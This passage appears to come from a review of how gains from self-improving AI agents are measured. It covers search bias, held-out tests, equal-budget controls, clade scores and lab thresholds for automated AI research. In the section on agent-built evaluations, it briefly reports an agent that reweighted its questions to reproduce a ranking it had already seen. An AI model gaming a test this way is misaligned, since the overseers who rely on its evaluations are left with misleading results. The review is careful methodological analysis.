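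Hu and Tang observed this within single runs. The gap between the loop's own score and its accuracy on unused questions grew over the first few generations. After 11 to 20 generations, the gap averaged 13.6 points with 16 questions, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256.

In one setting, Hu and Tang found that drawing new questions in every generation produced no better final instructions, even though a version that was lucky once would have to be lucky again. They also tried stricter rules for accepting changes, such as choosing a winner on half the questions and confirming it on the other half. Over whole runs, none of these rules beat keeping whichever version scored higher.

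A separate test for reporting did remove the average bias. It compared the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that had played no part in selection. Individual estimates of the gain were still off by about six points, because 64 questions is a small sample. A developer can therefore let the search be greedy, as long as the published gain is measured on enough tasks not used in the search.

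If several finalists are worth testing, the developer needs two unused sets of tasks, one for choosing among the finalists and another for reporting the winner's score. The second set can serve as a final test only once, so suites that regularly add newly written tasks make this easier.

### Repeated searches and a fair control

A single search may succeed because it happened to find a good idea early, so one success doesn't show that the method is reliable. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine three times on Polyglot, and the final scores averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. These must be scores on the 50 search tasks, since the average is far above the 30.7% on the full suite. The method reliably produces a high search score, but a loop of useless changes would too, because in every run the highest score among 30 equally capable agents is raised by chance.

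Repeating the search is more informative when the final test is larger. After a first result of 35.1%, Fu and colleagues ran SIFT with o3-mini three more times, and the scores on all 225 tasks ranged from 32.0% to 35.6%, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The 225 tasks overlap with those used in the search, but the overlap can't account for gains this large in every run.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, used a stricter design. They ran each method five times on Polyglot, with 60 tasks for the search and 166 held-out tasks for the final test. The agent with the best search score from each run took the final test, and nothing about that test fed back into the search. The starting agent solved 16.3% of the held-out tasks.

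HyperAgents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, gained 5.4 points on those tasks, or nine more solved, in the median run. A variant in which a language model forecasts the effect of each change before testing gained 13.3 points, or 22 tasks. The models and the search differ from those in the original Darwin Gödel Machine, so HyperAgents' smaller gain doesn't correct the earlier result, but it shows that gains can be modest when search and test are properly separate.

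A control is also necessary, because a higher score may come entirely from the search rather than from the agent's work on itself. Zhang and colleagues ran their loop with the original agent writing every change, rather than the improved agents. From a starting score of about 20% on SWE-bench Verified, this version reached 39.0%, against 50.0% for the full system. The loop therefore achieved about 19 of the full system's 30-point gain without any improvement in the agent doing the editing.

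The other 11 points are the study's best evidence for self-improvement in the stricter sense. The full system had more chances to get a high score by luck, because 51% of its new agents (about 41) could still edit code, compared with 33% (about 26) in the control. But that difference would raise the expected best score by only about a point. A bigger weakness is that the paper describes one run of the control, and another run might have scored higher or lower.

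The control also needs the same budget, both during the search and when the final agents are tested. One change the Darwin Gödel Machine found was to attempt a task several times and have a model pick the best patch. Anyone could give the original agent several attempts and the same way of choosing without running a search. Hu and Tang cite a 2026 study in which evolved harnesses did not consistently beat this sort of extra effort on an equal budget.

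Xie and colleagues counted the tokens used for both editing and testing. With equal token budgets, forecasting still found good agents sooner than HyperAgents did, scoring 10.9% higher on a measure that rewards early progress. They report a much larger advantage, 46%, over 40 generations when forecasting could use more tokens.

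## Whether gains carry over to new tasks and to improvement itself

An agent that does better on unseen Polyglot exercises may have learned only about Polyglot exercises. A developer who announces self-improvement usually means more than that, and may be making any of three claims:

- The agent got better at tasks, including tasks unlike those it practised on.
- The gain came from the agent's own change, not from a new base model or more computing power.
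- The agent got better at improving itself.

Held-out tasks can show that the agent got better at tasks, but not what caused the gain or whether the agent has become better at making improvements.

### Five levels of new tasks

A new task can be a similar puzzle or a completely different kind of work. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests self-improving agents at five levels between these extremes, using six games. Two are planning games: Farm, in which the agent buys seed, plants and harvests with limited cash, land and time, and Combat, a card game in which health and money carry over from one fight to the next. The reasoning games are Sweepmine, a version of Minesweeper, and Hero, in which the agent works out hidden rules from examples. The exploration games are a resource hunt in Minecraft and a maze called Astray.

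A program generates test instances for Farm, Combat, Sweepmine and Hero at five levels of difficulty. Farm instances range from four crops, eight plots and eight days at level 1 to 12 crops, 24 plots and 24 days at level 5. Minecraft and Astray have only five fixed test tasks each.

The researchers compared three methods, with the base model fixed. ACE keeps a written playbook of advice. AHE edits prompts, tools and control code. HyperAgents has an improver program that rewrites the code of the agent playing the game. After each practice game, every method received the moves and the score and could change the agent.

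| Level | Test tasks | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | The same instances again | 10 of 18 |
| G1 | New instances at the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| G2 | Harder instances of the same game | 14 of 18 |
| G3 | Another game of the same type | 9 of 18 |
| G4 | A game of another type | 5 of 8 |

The 18 cases are three methods, each tested on six games. The other eight cases got worse on repeated instances. The last row covers only HyperAgents.

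Agents improved more often on new instances than on ones they had already met, possibly because the two comparisons cover different stretches of the run. On new instances, Xu and colleagues compared the final agent with the original. On repeated tasks, they compared the current agent with the version from just before it first met the task, which may already have made most of its gains. The eight falls suggest that later changes often did nothing for earlier tasks or made them harder, but they don't suggest that the agents ended worse than they began.

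The paper reports normalized gains, which divide the change in score by the gap between the starting score and a reference score. It uses this reference instead of the maximum possible score. A Farm score of 1 matches the profit that a simple search program finds, and agents can score above 1. AHE's score on new Farm instances fell from 1.105 to 1.080, which counts as −33.8% because the reference score was only 1.179. That reference is HyperAgents' final score, so its reported 100% gain means that it scored highest, and further improvement may still be possible.

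Rankings by final score also changed on harder tasks, but rankings by normalized gain changed less. On Farm, HyperAgents finished ahead of AHE at the practised difficulty (1.179 to 1.080) but behind it on harder instances (0.942 to 1.069). AHE had started far ahead on the harder instances (1.073 to 0.857), and HyperAgents improved on them while AHE did not. In all four games with generated tests, the order of the three methods by normalized gain was the same at both difficulties. It changed only in Minecraft and Astray, where one task can easily decide the order.

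All three methods did better on Sweepmine after practising on Hero, but slightly worse on Hero after practising on Sweepmine. The results come without error estimates, so some of the small gains and losses may be due to chance.

### Games as a substitute for planning and repair

Farm and Combat are close to classical planning, and as on other planning suites, an agent may write a solver. AHE and HyperAgents both wrote one for Combat, and their scores on new instances rose from about 0.6 or 0.7 to 1.43. The agents became much better at Combat without any improvement in the base model's own planning.

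The case for using games to predict gains in code repair is weaker. Minesweeper requires inference from clues, which is a little like diagnosing a bug, but all the clues are on the board. None of the games has a vague bug report, thousands of lines of someone else's code, or old features that a fix might break. Xu and colleagues present the games as a complement to tests on real work. Nobody has yet shown that the agents that improve most on the games also improve most on repair suites.

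Labelling some games "planning" and others "reasoning" also needs evidence. HyperAgents did better on each of the two reasoning games after practising on Farm, a planning game, than after practising on that reasoning game itself. That could mean it had learned something general, such as how to recover from errors, or that the planning and reasoning games don't test separate skills. It was also easy to do better on Hero, one of the reasoning games, because practising on Hero had lowered HyperAgents' score from 0.100 to 0.085.

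### Gains on one suite, losses on another

In *RSI-Env*, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 30 hours to improve itself without naming any benchmark or showing it any scores. The agent, Qwen3.8-27B with a minimal harness, could rewrite the harness or retrain the model, and each accepted version then continued the work. The researchers set a broad goal in every run except one, in which the agent chose its own.

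| Goal | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (pass@3) | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% |
| Agent's own choice | 73.2% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% |
| Reasoning | 69.2% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 80.0% |
| Using tools | 70.2% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 80.0% |
| Knowledge | 53.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 88.0% |

Of the 16 scores after self-improvement, eight are higher than at the start, seven are lower and one is the same. No run improved on all four suites. A developer who tested the knowledge run only on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, would have seen its score rise from 82% to 85% and then 88%, but the same agent lost 12.2 points on GPQA Diamond, or about 24 of 198 science questions.

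The environment accepted any new version that was valid and ran, whatever its score, so selection of lucky scores can't explain the gains. Chance could still have affected the results, because there was only one run for each goal and some differences were small. The fall on Terminal-Bench from 12.4% to 9.0%, for example, means eight tasks solved instead of 11.

Coding agents show a similar pattern. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) had a model solve tasks from five suites and then rewrite its own 49-line harness. After five rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol's average on held-out tasks had risen by about five points. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 51.0% to 58.3%, averaged over three separate runs. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, which was not used in making the changes, was 78.0% before and after.

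The average score rose by 12.5 points across the five suites that played no part in the improvement, but nearly all of that gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, which tests searching through a large set of documents. The original harness passed the full output of every command to the model, so the results of one broad search could exceed the model's input limit and end the run. The new harness cut long outputs, and the score rose from 34% to 90%. The average gain on the other four suites was 1.6 points, which could be chance. The change carried over to tasks where long outputs had caused the old harness to fail.

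Two further rounds on a new kind of task then lowered the average on the original five suites by 2.7 points and the score on GAIA2, a suite for general assistants, from 47% to 38%. A rule added in the last round had made one category of GAIA2 tasks impossible. The loop had replayed some old tasks to prevent such losses, but the sample for that round contained none from the affected category.

### Learning from failures

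Many self-improvement loops use an agent's failures to improve it. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent can improve when it has only its failures to learn from. "Repair" here means succeeding at a task on a retry, not fixing code. The tasks were household chores in a simulator, customer service, shopping and using websites.

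For each of ten base models, the researchers collected tasks that the model had failed in all three attempts. The agents worked through these tasks, and after each failure they wrote notes or skills for themselves or changed their harness. They never learned the correct answer or received a score. The agents solved some of the failed tasks on a retry, but they improved little on unseen tasks, and some got worse. Extending the run to 800 tasks in the household simulator didn't help.

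Some of the successful retries would have happened even if the agent had learned nothing. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task has a 51% chance of failing it three times in a row, and it still has a 20% chance on the fourth attempt. Success on a retry is therefore weak evidence that the agent learned from the failure.

The agents often misread what had gone wrong. Human reviewers found that Qwen3.5-27B blamed the wrong cause in 53% of the updates to its notes on customer service tasks. In one case, an agent advised passing the customer to someone else after three failed explanations, although there were still repairs to try. Even when Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that people had confirmed as correct, agents in four of five set-ups did no better on unseen tasks than agents with no lessons. The correct lessons were too closely tied to the tasks they came from.

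Agents improved more on unseen tasks when they learned from successful runs, which show a whole sequence of steps that works, than when they learned from failures, which show only that something went wrong. The experiment withheld the agents' scores, which self-improvement loops usually provide, but telling agents how the grader had judged their failures helped only a little.

### A task set that gets harder

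Loops can also run out of useful practice when the tasks are far too hard or too easy for the agent, so Li and colleagues made the practice problems harder as their self-rewriting Lean agents improved.

The set always held 76 problems, from simple lemmas to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. After any generation whose best agent solved more than 30% of the problems, the program removed up to six that every agent in that generation had solved. It replaced each with a problem from the same level, or from the next level if the best agent was solving at least 70% of the problems at the current level.

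Scores from different generations are then no longer comparable, because an agent can improve while its score falls. Li and colleagues corrected for this by running the best agent again on each new set and updating a difficulty coefficient:

$$c_{\text{new}} = c_{\text{old}} \times \frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{new}}}$$

Each *r* is the best agent's solve rate on that set. If that agent solves 40% of the old set and 32% of the new one, *c* rises from 1 to 1.25, and an agent that solves 36% of the new set gets an adjusted score of 45%.

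The correction is useful for choosing which agents to develop, but not for measuring progress, because it depends on one agent's luck. Suppose the best agent's true solve rate is 36%, and it ranked first partly because it happened to score 40%. On a new set that is no harder, it would probably score about 36%, and the coefficient would rise by a factor of 1.11. Ten such errors in a row would nearly triple the coefficient. In the actual run it rose to 3.17, and we can't tell from the coefficient alone how much of that rise came from harder tasks.

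A practice set that changes therefore needs a fixed test set alongside it. Li and colleagues used 244 competition problems that never entered the practice set. The original agent solved 12.7% of them, and the best agent from the run with the changing practice set solved 45.1%. The best agent from a second run, whose 76 practice problems never changed, solved 32.0%. One agent from the ninth generation solved only 11.9%, slightly less than the original agent.

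The 13-point difference is much larger than the sampling error on 244 problems, but it is weaker evidence for moving sets than its size suggests. The researchers did only one run of each kind, and they tested nine agents from the moving-set run but only two from the other, which gave the moving-set run more chances of a high score. A second-generation agent from the moving-set run had also already solved 38.9% when at most 12 of the 76 practice problems could have changed. About half the advantage therefore appeared before the set had become much harder, and may have come from a lucky early change to the agent.

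SelfImprove-Bench gives some evidence against steadily raising the difficulty of practice tasks. In the Combat game, HyperAgents scored 1.314 on hard instances after practising on varied ones of medium difficulty, and 1.080 after practising on steadily harder ones. Variety did help in this game, since practising on a single instance led to a score of only 0.507.

### Crediting the gain to the agent's own change

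*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used two controls to find out what produced a gain. One was a twin agent that did the same tasks in the same order but kept nothing it learned. The other was the improved agent with its notes or skills switched off during the test. If an agent beats its twin but does just as well without its notes, the notes probably did not produce the gain.

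The EvoPathBench suite uses simulated trading and keeps the base model and tools fixed. A method called SkillBoost beat the twin by 1.597 on the suite's scale when the test markets resembled the practice ones, and by 0.537 when they differed more. Switching off what it had learned lowered its score by 1.238. SkillOpt, a method that maintains written skills, beat the twin by 0.763 in similar markets but scored below it in different ones. Switching off its skills made almost no difference across the held-out tests as a whole.

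The twin is also needed to measure what an agent forgets. After learning unrelated tasks, SkillBoost's agent did worse on an earlier kind of task in 21.3% of cases. The twin, which had learned nothing it could forget, did worse in 23.6%, so the agent's declines alone are not evidence of forgetting.

Failed runs can show what a harness change did. Xu sorted them into crashes, time-outs and wrong answers for agents that changed their own harness while the model stayed fixed. Almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from runs that had previously crashed or run out of time, while more than half of GLM-5.3's came from runs that had previously ended with a wrong answer. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote code that deleted old messages, including users' requests, and its average score fell by nine points.

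More computing power is harder to rule out as the cause of a gain, because a new harness may simply run for longer. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* therefore gives every version the same budget in dollars, covering both the model and the experiments it runs. Over eight days, the loop tested 99 rewrites of a research agent and accepted seven. The final version beat the original on four suites that the loop had never used, including one on weather forecasting. It also matched or beat a research agent that engineers had developed over two years. The final version did better than the original partly because it used short summaries in its prompts instead of its full history. This made typical prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the suites and left money for more attempts.

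That is good evidence that the new code caused the gain, since the model inside the agent also stayed the same. But it doesn't show an agent changing itself in the strict sense, because the engineers' agent, running on a stronger model, did all the rewriting. The improved versions never took over that job in the main run.

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, raise a different doubt about where gains come from. Their system, ELITE, never tests a new version on tasks. In each round, a model proposes several improvements to the agent's code, implements each one separately, reads the implementations and combines the compatible ones. The only checks are that the code runs and has the required parts. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the agent's score rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which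 both used scores to guide the search, reached 86.7% and 88.3%.

The two systems that used scores were ahead by only one or two tasks out of 60. A strong model probably learned enough about harnesses in training to fix a simple one by reading it. A higher score after such a loop shows that the agent's code improved, but not that the agent learned from experience. OpenAI's audit also suggests that all three scores are higher than an agent could legitimately get on the full suite. Unless a smaller share of these 60 tasks is broken, some passes may have come from known fixes.

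### Whether good agents have good descendants

A loop that develops its highest-scoring agents assumes that good problem-solvers also produce good successors. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption. They call an agent together with all its descendants a clade, a term from biology, and rate an agent by how well its whole clade does:

$$\text{clade score} = \frac{\text{tasks passed by the agent and its descendants}}{\text{tasks attempted by the agent and its descendants}}$$

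Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tasks and its two children pass 4 and 5. Agent B passes 4, but its two children pass 7 each. A's clade score is 15/30, or 50%, and B's is 18/30, or 60%. A search based only on the agents' own scores would develop A next, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would be more likely to choose B.

After each search finished, the researchers found the highest score among each agent's descendants and checked how well different measures had predicted it. For this test, they calculated the clade score without the branch containing the best descendant, because that branch includes the score being predicted.

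| Measure | Correlation on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks | Correlation on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Own score, in SICA's search | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Own score, in the Darwin Gödel Machine's search | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Clade score, in the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search | 0.78 | 0.63 |

A correlation of 0.44 means the agent's own score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in its best descendant's score, compared with about three fifths for the clade score on the same tasks.

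Noise explains part of the difference. An agent's score on only 10 tasks has a standard error of about 15 points, which would weaken the correlation even if good agents always had good descendants. Pooling results across a clade reduces this noise. The three measures also come from three different searches, each with its own agents.

More importantly, the clade score doesn't measure skill at self-improvement alone. Descendants inherit most of their code, so a clade may score well because an early version had a good editing tool that every later version kept. The finding shows that an agent's own score is a poor guide to which line of agents to develop, but it doesn't show that the agents in the better lines had become better at making improvements.

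Choosing parents by clade produced only slightly better agents. With 800 task attempts per search, this method's best agent solved 34 of the 60 tasks (56.7%), compared with 32 (53.3%) for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 30 (50.0%) for SICA. The method used less than half the processor time of the Darwin Gödel Machine, partly because it ran many steps at once.

Wang and colleagues also ran a longer search on all 500 tasks, which raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. They then tested the resulting agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 repair tasks, leaving out the 93 that are also in Verified. On the other 207, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, or by 11 tasks. So about two thirds of the gain carried over, though a difference of 11 tasks could be partly luck. With GPT-5 as the base model, the new agent solved one task fewer than the best human-designed agent. The researchers didn't report the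 original agent's score with GPT-5, so we can't tell how much of the gain carried over to that model.

### Direct tests of improvement at improving

In the main runs of SelfImprove-Bench, no agent ended up with a better improver, because all of them kept the improvement procedure they started with. The researchers had a language model sort the 915 changes that the three methods retained. About 88% were to prompts and memory, and 12% were to the rest of the harness. HyperAgents had permission to rewrite its improver, but none of its 345 retained changes did so.

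In a smaller experiment on Combat, Xu and colleagues applied the same method to an existing harness and explicitly invited changes to the improver. This time, 20% to 45% of the retained changes were to the improver, depending on the base model. With DeepSeek as the base model, the agent scored 1.326, compared with 1.207 when the improver was kept fixed. This is the right comparison, but with only one game and one score per version, it can't establish that the changes to the improver helped.

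The research-agent study described above includes a more careful test, called the ignition test. The researchers took the best version from the first 50 steps of the eight-day run and let it lead a new improvement loop. For comparison, the engineers' agent led another. Both loops started by improving the same agent, and the researchers ran each loop three times, with 50 steps per run.

The average final grades were 0.780 with the improved agent in charge and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The improved agent's runs got close to their final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the others. This speedup would be valuable, but the three runs of each kind varied too much to show whether it was real, and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

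The engineers' agent had led the original loop, so even a clear result would have shown only whether an agent produced by a loop can replace its human-designed leader. Testing whether the agent had become better at improving agents would require comparing it with its own original version in charge of the loop. The improved agent could be far better than that version and still only tie with the engineers' agent.

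*EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested one part of self-improvement, building the evaluation. A fully independent loop would have to make its own tests, and they would have to be cheap enough to run often. Nine AI agents each had three hours, $100 for their own running costs and $100 for trial runs to write at least 100 questions with working graders, covering coding, office work and reasoning. The researchers then ran the finished tests on 13 models and compared the results with 14 established benchmarks. The agents had never had scores for eight of those benchmarks.

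The main measure is how often a test puts two models in the same order as the benchmark does. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the benchmarks disagree with one another enough that no test could exceed about 91%. The best agent's test reached 75%. A simple baseline of 120 questions, drawn at random from public sources using human-set quotas, reached 68%. Only four of the eight agents whose tests ran to completion beat this baseline when compared on the same models.

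Coding was the worst area. On the coding benchmarks, the random sample ordered models correctly 75% of the time, compared with 72% for the best agent's test. The agents also made mistakes that could misdirect a self-improvement loop. One agent put almost all the weight on six of its 20 office questions because that reproduced the ranking it had seen.

Choosing between versions of one agent in a self-improvement loop is harder than this, because the versions are usually closer in ability than 13 different models. However, Zhang and colleagues gave each agent only one attempt, and building tests is only one part of improvement. An agent that is poor at building tests could still improve quickly with tests that people supplied.

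### What OpenAI and Anthropic use

Companies that build the strongest models define the danger of self-improvement by a model's effect on AI research instead of by a benchmark score. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set the "High" level for self-improvement at a model that helps each of its researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. One sign of the "Critical" level would be developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. In its policy that year, Anthropic asked whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

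OpenAI and Anthropic used both public suites and internal evaluations to test their models. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, a suite of machine-learning competitions, as well as private tasks, including code changes by its own staff and problems that had delayed its projects. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used the harder tasks in SWE-bench Verified and internal tasks such as speeding up code for AI chips. It also asked some of its researchers whether the model could replace a junior colleague.

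In such a review, a public suite is most useful for showing that a model can't do a research engineer's job. A low score is enough to show this, because the job requires at least being able to fix small bugs in familiar projects. A high score is only weak evidence that a model can do the job, since research also involves choosing what to try and noticing when a result is wrong. SWE-bench Verified is now too easy to rule out a leading model. The private tasks are closer to a research engineer's work, but outsiders can't check them.
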